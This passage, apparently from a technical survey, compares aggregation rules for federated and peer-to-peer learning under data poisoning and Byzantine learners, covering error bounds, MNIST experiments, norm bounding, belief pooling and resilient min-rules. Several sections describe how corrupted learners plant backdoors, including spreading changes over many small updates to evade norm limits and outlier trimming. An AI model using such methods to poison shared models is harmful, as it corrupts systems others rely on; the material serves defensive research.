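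Peng and colleagues describe a robust rule by a constant ρ. The rule's output is no farther from the honest average than ρ times the distance of the farthest honest input, so its error is at most ρξ. No rule has a finite ρ once half the learners are poisoned. When the poisoned share δ is below half, ρ is at least the smaller of δ/(1 − 2δ) and 1. With 10% poisoned, ρ is at least 0.125, so the mean has a better guarantee than any robust rule if A is below 1.25ξ. With 30% poisoned, the threshold rises to 2.5ξ.

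These errors determine where training can stall. After many rounds, the average of ‖∇L_H‖² is at most of the order of δ²A² for the mean and ρ²ξ² for a robust rule, with the same constant factor for both. The table gives these floors as multiples of ξ² when A = ξ. The rule FABA repeatedly discards the vector farthest from the current average.

| Rule | Error floor | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
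| Plain mean | δ² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA | δ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.020 | 9 |
| Centred clipping | δ | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The entries leave out constant factors and, for the trimmed mean, a factor that can be as large as the number of honest learners. They are also upper bounds, so a rule with a larger entry doesn't necessarily do worse on a particular dataset.

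Peng and colleagues also prove that when A is no larger than ξ, no method can improve on the mean's error floor by more than a constant factor. Suppose nine learners have one kind of data and the tenth has another. The tenth may be poisoned, or it may be honest while one of the nine is poisoned. A server with no information about which learners are honest must give the same answer in both cases, although the correct gradients differ. Its error in at least one case is therefore at least δ/2 times the smaller of A and ξ.

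### Accuracy on uneven data

To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained a small neural network on MNIST's handwritten digits with ten learners, one of them poisoned. The poisoned learner changed each label b to 9 − b with a fixed probability, so a 2 could become a 7. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for some settings. As before, a smaller α means more uneven data. LFighter, a defence designed for this kind of attack, groups similar gradients and discards the groups that look poisoned.

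| α | Labels changed | Plain mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 94.15 | 93.82 | 94.23 | 94.37 | 93.71 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 94.07 | 92.51 | 94.04 | 91.70 | 91.34 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.27 | 83.05 | 94.26 | 94.49 | 80.54 |
| 0.03 | 100% | 83.12 | 81.52 | 74.37 | 93.96 | 75.14 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 94.56 | 91.64 | 86.78 | 86.81 | 80.08 |
| 0.01 | 60% | 93.56 | 90.39 | 86.01 | 83.99 | 77.08 |
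| 0.01 | 100% | 85.05 | 82.78 | 77.31 | 81.62 | 72.58 |

At α = 0.01, the mean is the most accurate rule whether or not any labels are wrong. It beats the trimmed mean by more than 14 points even when all labels are correct, so much of its advantage comes from keeping honest learners' classes in the model.

At α = 0.1, the mean was about 11 points less accurate than FABA and LFighter when the poisoned learner changed all its labels, but it still reached 92.78% accuracy when the learner changed only 80% of them. FABA and LFighter probably did well here because the poisoned gradient differed enough from the honest ones for them to remove it.

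Peng and colleagues recommend the mean when data are sufficiently heterogeneous, or when the disturbance from wrong labels is comparable to the differences between honest gradients. This advice is hard to apply because the server's operator can't measure either quantity without knowing which learners are honest. But the operator may know something about how the data arose, for example that each hospital treats a different group of patients.

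The pattern also appeared in other tests. When each learner had data from only one class, the mean was the best rule for softmax regression on MNIST and for a larger network on CIFAR-10 photographs. It was usually still the best with two or three poisoned learners out of ten. When the learners had similar data, the mean did clearly worse than the robust rules in softmax regression.

### Averaging between peers

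In January 2026, Peng and colleagues extended the analysis to learners that exchange models with their neighbours, where the share of poisoned learners can differ between neighbourhoods. They define the global contamination rate, δ, as the share of poisoned learners in the whole network. The local contamination rate, δ_max, is the largest share of poisoned models among those that any one honest learner combines, including its own.

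The analysis assumes that gradients change smoothly as the parameters change, and that the distances A and ξ are finite. With a weighted mean whose weights preserve the network's average, the long-run bound on ‖∇L_H‖² at the honest learners' average model is of the order of

δ²A².

This is the same as with a server. The shape of the network affects how quickly the learners approach agreement, but not the final bound. For a robust rule, the corresponding bound is of the order of

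(ρ²/(1 − λ − 4ρ)² + β²)ξ²,

and it holds only if λ + 4ρ is below 1. The constant λ is 0 when every honest learner is a neighbour of every other, and it grows as the connections between them become sparser. The constant β is 0 when all honest learners have equal influence on the result. The constant ρ now depends on the local contamination rate, and for the trimmed mean it is of the order of δ_max/(1 − 2δ_max).

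The trimmed mean's guarantee requires ρ below 1/4 even when the honest network is fully connected. Ignoring constants, the guarantee therefore holds only if at most one in six of the models around any honest learner is poisoned.

The weighted mean can outperform robust rules under three conditions, provided that the learners' data differ so much that A and ξ are of similar size.

- The global contamination rate is lower than the local one.
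- The honest learners can't all reach one another without going through a poisoned learner.
- The honest learners have few connections to one another, and the local contamination rate is high.

The argument for the condition on contamination rates uses lower bounds as well as upper ones. When A and ξ are of similar size, the best possible worst-case error is of the order of δ_max²ξ² for a large class of robust rules and δ²ξ² for the weighted mean. The rules in this class return the honest learners' model whenever those learners agree exactly and form a majority. They include the trimmed mean and FABA but not centred clipping. The worst case involves a specially constructed network, and a robust rule may do better on others.

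The robust rules can fail to meet the requirement on λ and ρ when the honest network is disconnected, or when it is sparse and the local contamination rate is high. They may still work in these cases, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

### One digit per learner on two networks

Peng and colleagues illustrate the effect of the network with softmax regression on MNIST. Each of ten learners had images of only one digit, and one learner replaced each label b with 9 − b. The researchers compared the weighted mean with five robust rules, including the trimmed mean, FABA and centred clipping.

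In one network, a two-castle graph, the most exposed honest learner combined nine models, one of them poisoned, so the local rate was 1/9, compared with a global rate of 1/10. In the other, a fan graph, the nine honest learners formed a line and the poisoned learner was connected to all of them. An honest learner at the end of the line combined its own model with one honest neighbour's and the poisoned one, which raised the local rate to 1/3.

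The weighted mean remained accurate on both networks. On the fan graph, the robust rules lost much of their accuracy and fell behind it.

The weights help explain the difference. Peng and colleagues set the weight between two neighbours to 1/(1 + m), where m is the larger of their neighbour counts. The poisoned learner has nine neighbours, so every honest learner gives its model a weight of only 1/10. At the end of the line, the trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest of three values for each parameter. If only one learner knows a digit, its neighbours can easily trim away what it has learned before that knowledge spreads further along the line.

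The design of the experiment favours the mean in one respect. Only one learner has examples of each digit, so nobody has correct labels for the poisoned learner's digit, and the combined model can't learn it properly under any aggregation rule. The false labels mainly damage accuracy on that digit, while a rule that excludes an honest learner can stop the model from learning a second one. Removing the poisoned learner would be more useful if several honest learners also had its digit.

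In another test, the poisoned learner was on a line between two groups of honest learners. The weighted mean was again the best rule when each learner had its own classes. A learner with wrong labels still averages and forwards models correctly, so information could pass through it from one group to the other. A Byzantine learner in the same position could forward false models or none at all, so the result would no longer apply.

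Robust rules did better when the learners had similar data. On the fan graph, for example, a version of FABA for peers outperformed the weighted mean. With a larger network trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the mean was less accurate than the robust rules on even and mildly uneven data. When each learner had its own classes, the mean came second to a rule that approximates the geometric median.

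### Limiting the length of each update

If nothing about the corruption limits its size, the server can impose a limit. Under norm bounding, it shortens every update longer than M to length M, keeps its direction, and then averages:

average of Δᵢ / max(1, ‖Δᵢ‖/M),

where Δᵢ is learner i's change to the shared parameters. This is the same as one step of centred clipping that starts from no change. An honest learner with an unusually long update loses some influence, but the server doesn't discard it.

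Suppose 100 learners have equal weight and M, the maximum length of an update, is 1. Replacing one learner's update can move the average by at most 2/100, or 0.02, which happens when an update of length 1 is reversed. Ten corrupted learners together can move it by at most 0.2. If the weights depend on how many examples learners claim to have, one that claims half of the total could move the average by 1.

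Norm bounding is practical because the server can treat each update separately. *FedGraM* (2025) describes it as a widely used variation of federated averaging that is simple enough to combine with cryptographic privacy tools. The server can fix the bound M in advance or estimate it during training.

Shortening updates to a maximum length, M, was a response to model replacement, in which a corrupted learner multiplies its update until the average becomes the model the attacker wants. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) assumes that the attacker knows M and always stays within it. The server can also add a little random noise after shortening the updates. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that this combination made model replacement less successful on handwritten characters divided by writer.

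A high limit M gives attackers more influence, while a low one slows honest learning. *SparseFed* (2021) points out that a fixed limit also becomes looser during training, because honest updates shrink as learners reduce their step sizes. If 99 honest updates have shrunk to length 0.01 and M is still 1, one corrupted update can outweigh all of them together. The paper proposes lowering M as the step size falls.

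### An average among three laboratories

An organisation can also try to exclude corrupted contributors before training starts. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, three US national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons, have data they can't easily share. According to Sandia's *ASC Federated Models*, their joint project aims to develop large generative models for this work and shorten modernisation cycles that last more than a decade. Carlson (2026) writes in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* that existing language models are of limited use because the relevant data aren't on the internet. The project started from Meta's Llama 3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

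Sandia Lab News (2025) reported a working prototype in December 2025. The laboratories use a form of federated averaging, which they run through Nvidia's open-source program NVFlare. They also had to prepare their data in a common format.

Homeland Security Newswire reprinted the account in January 2026 as *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. According to the article, a memorandum between executives at the three laboratories covers data management and the transfer of parameters. The article describes no defence against a corrupted laboratory and gives no accuracy figures. It is evidence that vetted institutions can organise this kind of training, but not that their average would survive a serious fault.

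Robust rules would also be poorly suited to a group of only three members. Krum needs at least five learners to tolerate one corrupted learner. The trimmed mean would keep only one of the three values for each parameter, even though the project aims to combine what each laboratory knows. The average still passes on a third of any error, so if a mistake in preparing one laboratory's data raised a parameter by 0.3, the shared value would rise by 0.1. Agreed procedures and checks at each laboratory have to catch such mistakes.

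### Small, persistent and targeted changes

One Byzantine learner can set the average to any value it chooses if nothing limits the size of updates. Even with a limit, it can push the model a little in every round. The effect of these pushes depends on whether the honest learners' updates move the model back.

Suppose 99 honest learners each send an update of 0.1 × (10 − θ), which moves the shared parameter θ towards 10. One corrupted learner always sends +1, the largest update allowed. The parameter settles at about 10.1, where the honest updates cancel the corrupted one. But if the honest data contain no information about the parameter, the honest updates are zero, so the parameter rises by 0.01 per round and has moved by 10 after 1,000 rounds.

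A backdoor's secret trigger seldom appears in honest data, so honest learners may do little to correct the model's response to it. This lets an attacker spread the change over many small updates. *Neurotoxin* (2022) presents a method for making backdoors last longer and tests it mostly against norm bounding with weak noise. It also notes that research which found poisoning ineffective in federated learning had mainly studied attacks on overall accuracy.

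*Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) treats norm bounding, which limits the size of each update, as necessary against model replacement but says the remaining threat is debated. *SparseFed* points out that a limit can even help an attacker by making its updates less conspicuous. In its experiments, though, adding a limit made an attack on the trimmed mean much less effective when the attackers didn't collude.

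Discarding outliers doesn't reliably prevent targeted changes either. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023) reports that a backdoor still succeeded every time when peers removed the highest and lowest values before averaging, and that norm bounding was also ineffective in this setting. A very low limit on neighbours' updates would leave each peer learning mostly from its own data, which removes much of the benefit of working together.

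Wrong labels can also be targeted. In the spam-filter example, a hacker could mislabel only one sender's spam as legitimate. Those messages might make up so little of the email that the honest loss hardly changes. The average would then still satisfy its error bound, even though the filter let that sender's spam through.

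## The case for combining beliefs instead of parameters

A parameter value records a learner's answer but not how much evidence the learner has for it. In the example with inputs 1 and 0, averaging the parameters gave 50 because the uninformed learner's starting value of 100 counted as much as the other learner's estimate of 0, which was based on evidence. Suppose each learner instead reports a belief about θ, and both start from a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 100. If the observations have noise of standard deviation 1, the informed learner's belief moves to a mean of 0.01 with a standard deviation of about 1, while the other learner's belief doesn't change. Averaging the two means, each weighted by its precision (one divided by the variance), gives 0.02.

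Combining beliefs also solves the problem with the two straight lines. Each learner can send a normal distribution over slope and intercept, which shows which combinations of the two its data determine well. If the learners start from very wide beliefs and their data are equally noisy, weighting their beliefs by precision gives the pooled fit, 3x − 1, after one exchange.

On this view, learners should therefore exchange probabilities over hypotheses that mean the same thing to all of them. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, point out that a probability distribution has the same format whatever sensor, model or preprocessing produced it, so very different learners can combine their distributions. They also stress that no single method of combining distributions is best for every purpose.

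### Linear and logarithmic pools

*Social Learning with Partial Information Sharing* (Bordignon, Matta and Sayed, 2019) gives the example of sensors that have to decide together whether it is sunny, rainy or snowing. A thermometer shows that it is too warm for snow, so its belief in sun, rain and snow is (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). A microphone picks up no sound of rain, so its belief is (0.49, 0.02, 0.49). Neither sensor can identify the weather alone, but their combined beliefs favor sun.

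A linear pool takes the weighted average of the probabilities for each hypothesis:

p(h) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(h), with weights wᵢ that sum to one.

With equal weights, the result is (0.49, 0.255, 0.255). The probability of sun hasn't risen, because an average can't exceed the highest value that goes into it.

A logarithmic pool takes a weighted geometric mean and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

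p(h) ∝ Π pᵢ(h)^wᵢ.

With equal weights, the geometric means are 0.49 for sun and about 0.099 for each of the others, so sun gets about 0.71 after rescaling. A low probability from either sensor greatly lowers a hypothesis's combined probability. The effect is even stronger under a rule that takes the lowest probability any learner gives each hypothesis and then rescales. The minima are 0.49, 0.02 and 0.02, so sun gets about 0.92.

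Oddly, the probability the logarithmic pool gives sun depends on whether the sensors report rain and snow separately. If they had reported only the probabilities of "sun" and "no sun", both would have sent (0.49, 0.51), and every one of these rules would have given sun 0.49. The dependence is useful in this example because the two sensors rule out different alternatives, which the combined "no sun" probability would hide.

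The linear pool gives the same answer whether learners add up probabilities before or after pooling. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* calls this property coherent marginalisation. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula combines it with the logarithmic pool's main advantage, which concerns new evidence. (Rules that simply adopt one learner's belief are an exception.)

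### Shared evidence and double counting

Suppose both sensors receive the same satellite report, which is ten times as likely in rain as in sun or snow. They can update their beliefs before pooling, or pool first and update the result. With the linear pool, the probability of rain is about 0.54 if they update first and about 0.77 if they pool first. With the logarithmic pool, it is about 0.63 either way.

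A pool is externally Bayesian if it gives the same result whether the learners' beliefs are updated on shared data before or after pooling. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) cites a proof that logarithmic pools whose weights sum to one are the only such pools, if the result for each hypothesis depends only on the probabilities the learners give that hypothesis. *LLM-Prior* (2025), a proposal for combining the starting beliefs of several learners, uses the logarithmic pool mainly for this reason.

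The weights must sum to one so that the shared evidence counts only once. Multiplying the sensors' updated beliefs together, which gives each a weight of 1, would double count the satellite report, making it favour rain by a factor of 100 instead of 10.

Learners with separate data have the opposite problem. If only the thermometer had received the satellite report, the equal-weight logarithmic pool would reduce its factor from 10 to √10, or about 3.2. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that the logarithmic pool averages the strength of the learners' evidence, which raises the question of why they shouldn't add it instead. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) describes the corresponding property of multiplication, which gives the same result whether one learner updates on its private evidence before or after pooling. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding*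 (2016) notes that external Bayesianity is no argument for the logarithmic pool when learners have distinct data.

If n learners start from the same belief p₀ and their evidence is independent given the truth, the correct combination is

p(h) ∝ p₀(h)^(1−n) · Π pᵢ(h).

The factor with p₀ corrects for another kind of double counting. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and two clinics run independent tests on the same patient. Each result is nine times as likely if the patient is ill as if the patient is healthy, so each clinic puts the probability of illness at 50%. Multiplying the two beliefs and rescaling gives 50% again, because the 10% starting rate has counted twice. With the p₀ factor, it counts once, and the result is 90%.

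If the thermometer and the microphone both began with equal probabilities for all three kinds of weather, the formula gives sun a probability of 0.92. The minimum also gives 0.92, but only because of the values in this example.

To apply the formula, whoever combines the beliefs has to know the starting belief and how the learners' evidence overlaps. Koliander and colleagues point out more generally that the distributions alone usually don't contain enough information to compute what all the data together imply. Evidence also overlaps easily among peers. If a learner tells a neighbour its belief and the neighbour repeats it back, the learner will count its own evidence again if it multiplies the beliefs.

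### One false belief

Suppose a corrupted third learner assigns probabilities of 0.001 to sun, 0.001 to rain and 0.998 to snow. The table shows the combined probabilities before and after adding this learner.

| Rule | Two honest sensors | With the corrupted learner |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.49, 0.255, 0.255 | 0.33, 0.17, 0.50 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.71, 0.14, 0.14 | 0.21, 0.07, 0.72 |
| Product | 0.92, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.02, 0.001, 0.98 |
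| Minimum | 0.92, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.91 |

All four rules now favour snow, but the linear pool favours it least. A corrupted learner with a weight of one third can't change any probability in the linear pool by more than one third. With the other rules, a single learner can veto a hypothesis by giving it a probability close to zero. Honest learners use the same power to rule out false hypotheses, so a rule that combines partial knowledge well needs some protection against false vetoes.

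### Non-Bayesian social learning

In the weather example, each sensor reports once, but research on networks usually assumes that learners keep observing and exchanging beliefs with their neighbours. A fully Bayesian learner would then have to work out which observations each belief it receives is based on, and which of those it has already counted. Su and Vaidya (2016), in *Defending Non-Bayesian Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, note that this takes too much memory and computation for many applications. They credit Jadbabaie and colleagues with a simpler approach, non-Bayesian social learning, in which learners apply Bayes' rule only to their own observations.

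1. Each learner makes a new observation x. It multiplies its probability for each hypothesis h by ℓᵢ(x | h), the probability of seeing x if h is true, and rescales.
2. It sends the resulting belief to its neighbours.
3. It pools its own belief with those it receives, using a linear or a logarithmic pool.

No learner has to be able to identify the truth alone. What matters is how well each learner's data separate two hypotheses, which the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures:

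Kᵢ(h, h′) = Σ ℓᵢ(x | h) log(ℓᵢ(x | h)/ℓᵢ(x | h′)), summed over the possible observations x.

This is the average evidence for h over h′ that one observation gives learner i when h is true. It is zero if the learner's observations are equally likely under both hypotheses. The standard condition, global identifiability, requires that for every pair of hypotheses at least one learner has a positive K. The thermometer and the microphone meet this condition because the thermometer separates sun from snow, the microphone separates sun from rain, and both separate rain from snow.

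The network is also usually required to be strongly connected, which means that messages can travel from any learner to any other, possibly through several neighbours. Under these two conditions, both pools lead every learner to the truth when nobody is corrupted.

Some evidence is lost when learners exchange beliefs instead of data. Suppose two learners each see a coin flip in every round. Under one hypothesis their coins always match, and under the other they always differ. Either way, each learner sees a fair coin, so neither learner's belief changes and exchanging beliefs doesn't help. If they exchanged their observations, they would know after one round which hypothesis is true. Global identifiability excludes this case because it requires that some learner can distinguish the hypotheses using only its own data.

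### The min-rule

Averaging beliefs slows learning when only a few learners are well informed, because the others' beliefs dilute theirs. *A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning* (Mitra, Richards and Sundaram, 2019) therefore replaces the average with a minimum. Each learner keeps two beliefs, a local one based only on its own observations and a shared one that it sends to others.

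1. It updates its local belief on its new observation by Bayes' rule.
2. For each hypothesis, it takes the lowest of its new local probability, its own previous shared probability and its neighbours' previous shared probabilities.
3. It rescales these minima so that they sum to one. The result is its new shared belief, which it sends to its neighbours.

If a learner's own data are evidence against a false hypothesis, its local probability for that hypothesis falls towards zero regardless of what its neighbours send. The low value then spreads through the network because each learner takes the minimum of its own and its neighbours' values. Repeating a message doesn't change the minimum, whereas multiplying the probabilities would count the same evidence more than once.

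Mitra and colleagues prove that when a few misleading observations make one learner doubt the truth, taking the minimum almost never spreads this doubt and deepens it in every round. After some time, every honest learner's local and shared probability for the truth stays above some positive number η. The lowest of these values is then also above η, and step 3 divides it by a sum that is never more than one, so rescaling can't push the probability below η in later rounds. The proof requires every learner to start with a positive probability for every hypothesis.

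The main result concerns how fast learners reject a false hypothesis h when h* is true. Under the min-rule, the probability of h eventually shrinks at least as fast as

exp(−t · max Kᵢ(h*, h)),

where t is the number of rounds and the maximum is over all learners. Everyone therefore learns at least as fast, in the long run, as the learner best able to reject h. With a logarithmic pool, the rate is a weighted average of the learners' values of Kᵢ, with weights that depend on how central each learner is in the network. With a linear pool, it is at most that average.

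Mitra and colleagues illustrate the difference with five learners, only one of whom has informative data. This learner sees a signal with probability 0.5 under the true hypothesis and 0.7 under the false one, so K is about 0.087. Under the min-rule, the probability of a false hypothesis would fall to one in a million after about 160 observations, compared with about 790 under the logarithmic pool with equal influence. When the researchers added five more uninformative learners, the min-rule's rate stayed the same, while the logarithmic pool's rate halved.

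These rates are still lower than the learners' combined data would allow. If n learners pooled their independent observations, the rate would be the sum of their values of K. For ten equally well-informed learners, this sum is ten times the maximum or the average. The min-rule then guarantees no more than each learner could achieve alone, whereas averaging gradients from ten learners does reduce sampling noise. The min-rule is therefore more useful when learners know different things than when they hold small samples of the same data.

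Learners can also save communication by sending the probability of only one hypothesis per round. *Distributed Learning with Partial Information Sharing* (Rao and Vyavahare, 2024) proves that the min-rule keeps its guaranteed long-run rate if learners choose that hypothesis at random each round and estimate the missing probabilities from earlier messages. The guarantee fails if they always report on the same hypothesis.

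Bordignon and colleagues show how this kind of failure can happen with a logarithmic pool. Their learners saw normally distributed data with a true mean of 0 and considered means of 0, 0.2 and 1. They shared only their probability for 0.2 and divided the rest equally between the other two. The learners became certain that the mean was 0.2, because that fits the data better than an equal mixture of the distributions with means 0 and 1.

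### A min-rule that withstands false vetoes

In their resilient version, Mitra and colleagues assume that at most f of any honest learner's neighbours are Byzantine. An honest learner updates its local belief as before, then proceeds as follows.

1. If it has at least 2f + 1 neighbours, it sorts their probabilities for each hypothesis and drops the f highest and the f lowest.
2. It takes the minimum of the remaining probabilities and its own local probability, and rescales the results.
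3. If it has fewer than 2f + 1 neighbours, it ignores them and uses its local belief.

Because the rule takes a minimum, dropping the highest values never changes the result. In effect, the learner uses the (f + 1)th lowest probability among its neighbours. At least one honest neighbour reported a probability that low or lower, so corrupted learners can't rule out a hypothesis on their own.

This protection can also discard honest evidence. If the rule treats the thermometer, the microphone and the corrupted learner as three neighbours with f = 1, it keeps only the middle value for each hypothesis, which gives (0.49, 0.02, 0.49). This removes both the false veto and the thermometer's evidence against snow. A learner that receives these three reports cannot tell whether the thermometer is honest.

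Suppose instead that there are two thermometers, two microphones and the same corrupted learner. Dropping one value at each end now removes one thermometer's low value for snow but keeps the other's. The minima are then 0.49, 0.02 and 0.02, so sun gets 0.92 again.

The general condition requires the same kind of redundancy in both the data and the network. Mitra and colleagues call a learner a source agent for a pair of hypotheses if its own data can distinguish between them. Their theorem requires every group of non-source learners to have at least one member with 2f + 1 or more neighbours outside the group. At least f + 1 of these neighbours are honest, so if the honest ones all reject a false hypothesis, one of their low probabilities survives the filter. The information can then spread from the sources to everyone else. Unless every learner is a source for a pair of hypotheses, that pair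 must have at least 2f + 1 sources. Checking the condition takes a practical amount of computation, even for large networks.

Under this condition, every honest learner still becomes certain of the truth, but the guaranteed learning rate is lower because it depends on the honest source with the smallest K instead of the largest. If the honest sources have K values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.01, the guaranteed rate falls from 0.5 to 0.01. Actual learning may be faster, but a filter that drops the lowest values may drop those of the best-informed learners.

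Mitra and colleagues tested the rule on nine learners with three hypotheses. From round 20, one corrupted learner always reported a probability of 0.1 for the true hypothesis and 0.45 for each alternative. An honest learner that couldn't identify the true hypothesis from its own data still learned it under the resilient rule, but not under the linear or logarithmic pools. The experiment tests only one fairly simple attack, so the theorem is stronger evidence because it covers any behaviour by the corrupted learners.

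### Su and Vaidya's earlier rules

Su and Vaidya had approached the same problem through consensus, in which honest learners move towards a common value despite false messages. Their first method allows for up to f corrupted learners and uses vectors of log probabilities, with one entry for each of the m hypotheses. A learner takes every possible selection of (m + 1)f + 1 vectors from those available to it. By Tverberg's theorem, it can split each selection into f + 1 groups so that some weighted average of each group's vectors gives the same point. At least one of the f + 1 groups comes entirely from honest learners, so the shared point is a weighted average of honest beliefs. The learner averages these points with its own vector and adds the evidence from its observations.

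This method needs an impractical amount of computation. With 50 vectors and f = 1, there are about 2 million selections for three hypotheses and 121 billion for ten. The network condition also becomes harder to meet as the number of hypotheses, m, grows. It applies to every network that can result from removing the corrupted learners and up to mf other incoming links at each honest learner. Each resulting network must contain exactly one group whose members can all reach one another and receive nothing from outside the group, and this group must be able to distinguish the truth from every alternative.

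Su and Vaidya's second method avoids both problems by comparing two hypotheses at a time. For every ordered pair, each learner keeps a log ratio measuring how much more likely the first hypothesis is than the second. The learner drops the f highest and f lowest ratios received from its neighbours, averages the rest with its own, and adds the log likelihood ratio of its observations. Computation now grows with m²n log n, and the network has to tolerate the loss of only f links per honest learner, whatever the number of hypotheses. Su and Vaidya show that no method based on consensus can work under a weaker network condition.

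With m hypotheses, the resilient min-rule updates 2m numbers per learner, while Su and Vaidya's method updates m(m − 1). For ten hypotheses, that is 20 instead of 90. The min-rule also produces an ordinary belief, whereas Su and Vaidya's method produces ratios. The ratios for the truth grow without limit, which Mitra and colleagues consider hard to verify in practice. The ratios may also be inconsistent with one another because each pair of hypotheses has its own filter, so a learner can't always turn them into one probability distribution.

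An earlier paper on the min-rule, *A New Approach for Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Extensions to Byzantine-Resilience* (Mitra, Richards and Sundaram, 2019), points out that the rule's limit on corruption is also more general. Su and Vaidya allow f corrupted learners in the whole network, whereas the min-rule allows f in each honest learner's neighbourhood, so a large network may contain many more than f in total. In a fully connected network the two limits are almost the same, and for each pair of hypotheses both approaches need 2f + 1 learners who can tell the two apart, unless every learner can.

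In Su and Vaidya's methods, a learner adds the evidence from all its observations so far in every round, so after t rounds its first observation has counted t times. With no corrupted learners, the probability of a false hypothesis falls roughly as exp(−Ct²) for some constant C. This is eventually faster than the min-rule, although Mitra and colleagues describe the min-rule's rate as better than all existing ones. But it is faster than the data justify, since the exponent would grow only in proportion to t even for a learner that saw everybody's independent observations. The learners find the truth, but their probabilities are overconfident along the way.

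### The median of several posteriors

Learners who communicate only once can combine whole probability distributions with a median. A learner's posterior is its belief after seeing its data. In *Robust and Scalable Bayes via a Median of Subset Posterior Measures*, Minsker, Srivastava and colleagues (2014) divide a dataset into separate subsets, compute a posterior from each, and take the geometric median of these posteriors. This median is defined as it is for vectors, except that the distances are between probability distributions.

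They prove that the median is much more reliable than the individual posteriors. Suppose each unaffected posterior is within a distance ε of the truth with probability at least 6/7. Then the probability that the median is more than 1.52ε from the truth shrinks exponentially as the number of subsets grows. The theorem allows nearly a third of the subsets to be corrupted, and a more general version allows nearly half. If 5 of 50 subsets are corrupted, the probability that the median is off by more than 1.52ε is at most about 0.1%.

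The amount of corruption this covers depends on where the bad data are. If the 50 subsets have 200 observations each, the guarantee holds even if all 1,000 observations in five subsets are wrong. But six bad observations in six different subsets would exceed the limit of five corrupted subsets. Minsker and colleagues state that the breakdown point, measured as a share of individual observations, is generally zero when subsets become large. The method therefore handles a few corrupted learners better than occasional errors in everyone's data.

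The geometric median doesn't suit learners who know different things. It is always a weighted average of the posteriors, so it is a linear pool, with weights that depend on how close the beliefs are to one another. It can't assign sun a probability above 0.49 if no sensor does. With two thermometers, two microphones and the corrupted learner, the geometric median is exactly the microphones' belief, (0.49, 0.02, 0.49), while the resilient min-rule assigns sun 0.92. The guarantee for the median assumes that most subsets are informative enough to get close to the truth on their own.

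### When no hypothesis fits everyone

All the rules for networks assume that the hypotheses are fixed in advance and that each learner knows how probable its observations would be under each one. The guarantees for the min-rule also require that the same hypothesis be true for every learner. Mitra and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't in general handle learners whose data fit no single hypothesis.

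Heterogeneous learners can easily break this requirement. Suppose one learner's users say "sick" as praise, another's say it as a complaint, and the two hypotheses are these two meanings. If the evidence is equally strong on both sides, the min-rule leaves each learner almost certain of its own users' meaning, even though the learners exchange beliefs in every round. Each learner keeps receiving a low probability for that meaning, but its own data give the other meaning an even lower one.

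Logarithmic pooling behaves better here. Su and Vaidya note that when no learners are corrupted, their method can find the hypothesis that best explains all the observations together. For example, if two learners have true slopes of 2 and 4 and the hypotheses are 2, 3 and 4, an equal-weight logarithmic pool settles on 3. But it can only choose the best of the hypotheses it is given. If those were just 2 and 4, both would fit equally badly on average, and random variation would determine which one the pool favored.

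Large neural networks rarely have a suitable list of hypotheses. Their parameters could serve as hypotheses, as slopes and intercepts do for straight lines, but a normal distribution over a million parameters has about 500 billion separate variances and covariances. The same parameter can also mean different things in different learners' networks, because the hidden units can be in a different order. In the earlier network for the absolute value of x, two learners could be nearly certain of opposite orders. If their beliefs are normal distributions with equal spread, the logarithmic pool is centred on zero weights, as the plain average was.

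The possible labels of a single image are a better set of hypotheses, since "cat" and "dog" mean the same thing for every learner. But a network's output probabilities often don't reflect the gaps in its training data. Suppose a learner that has never seen a cat is shown a picture of one and assigns probabilities (0.001, 0.900, 0.099) to cat, dog and horse, while a learner that has never seen a horse assigns (0.950, 0.049, 0.001). The logarithmic pool gives dog 0.84 and the minimum gives it 0.96, although the second learner was right. The first learner's low value for cat looks like evidence against cats but comes only from missing data. A Bayesian learner would have kept a substantial probability for a class it had no data on.

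These methods are therefore better suited to problems such as target tracking, where Koliander and colleagues say they are widely used, or recognizing an object with several aerial robots, which Mitra and colleagues mention. Engineers can often list the possible states in such problems and measure how each sensor responds to them. A group that trains neural networks could use several finished models as its list of hypotheses and let each learner score them on its own data. The group would still have to train those models first, and if the learners' data differ enough, none of the models may suit everyone.

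## The case for keeping several models

Suppose half of the learners have data that follow y = 2x and the other half have data that follow y = 4x. Averaging their models gives a slope of about 3, which fits neither group, and any other shared slope is wrong for at least half of the learners. No rule for combining the slopes into one can fix this, because each learner's slope is already right for its own data. The alternative is to keep more than one set of parameters.

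Separate models can also make corruption easier to resist, because the guarantees for robust rules weaken as honest contributions differ more from one another. Among learners with the same slope and similar inputs, gradients differ only because of sampling noise, so the guarantee is much tighter than for the mixed group.

The drawback is that each model learns from less data. Suppose two learners each estimate a number, the true values are 9 and 11, and the estimates are independent and unbiased, each with a variance of 4. The expected squared error for each learner is 4 if they work alone. If they both use the average of their estimates, it is 3, of which 2 comes from variance and 1 from bias, because the average has an expected value of 10, which is 1 away from each true value. With four times as much data, the error is 1 if they work alone and 1.5 if they share. Differences between learners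 therefore justify separate models only when there is enough data to learn each model well.

### Grouping similar learners

Ghosh, Hong and colleagues (2019) present a three-stage method in *Robust Federated Learning in a Heterogeneous Environment*. They assume that honest learners fall into K groups and that all members of a group draw their data from the same distribution.

1. Each learner trains a model on its own data and sends the parameters to the server.
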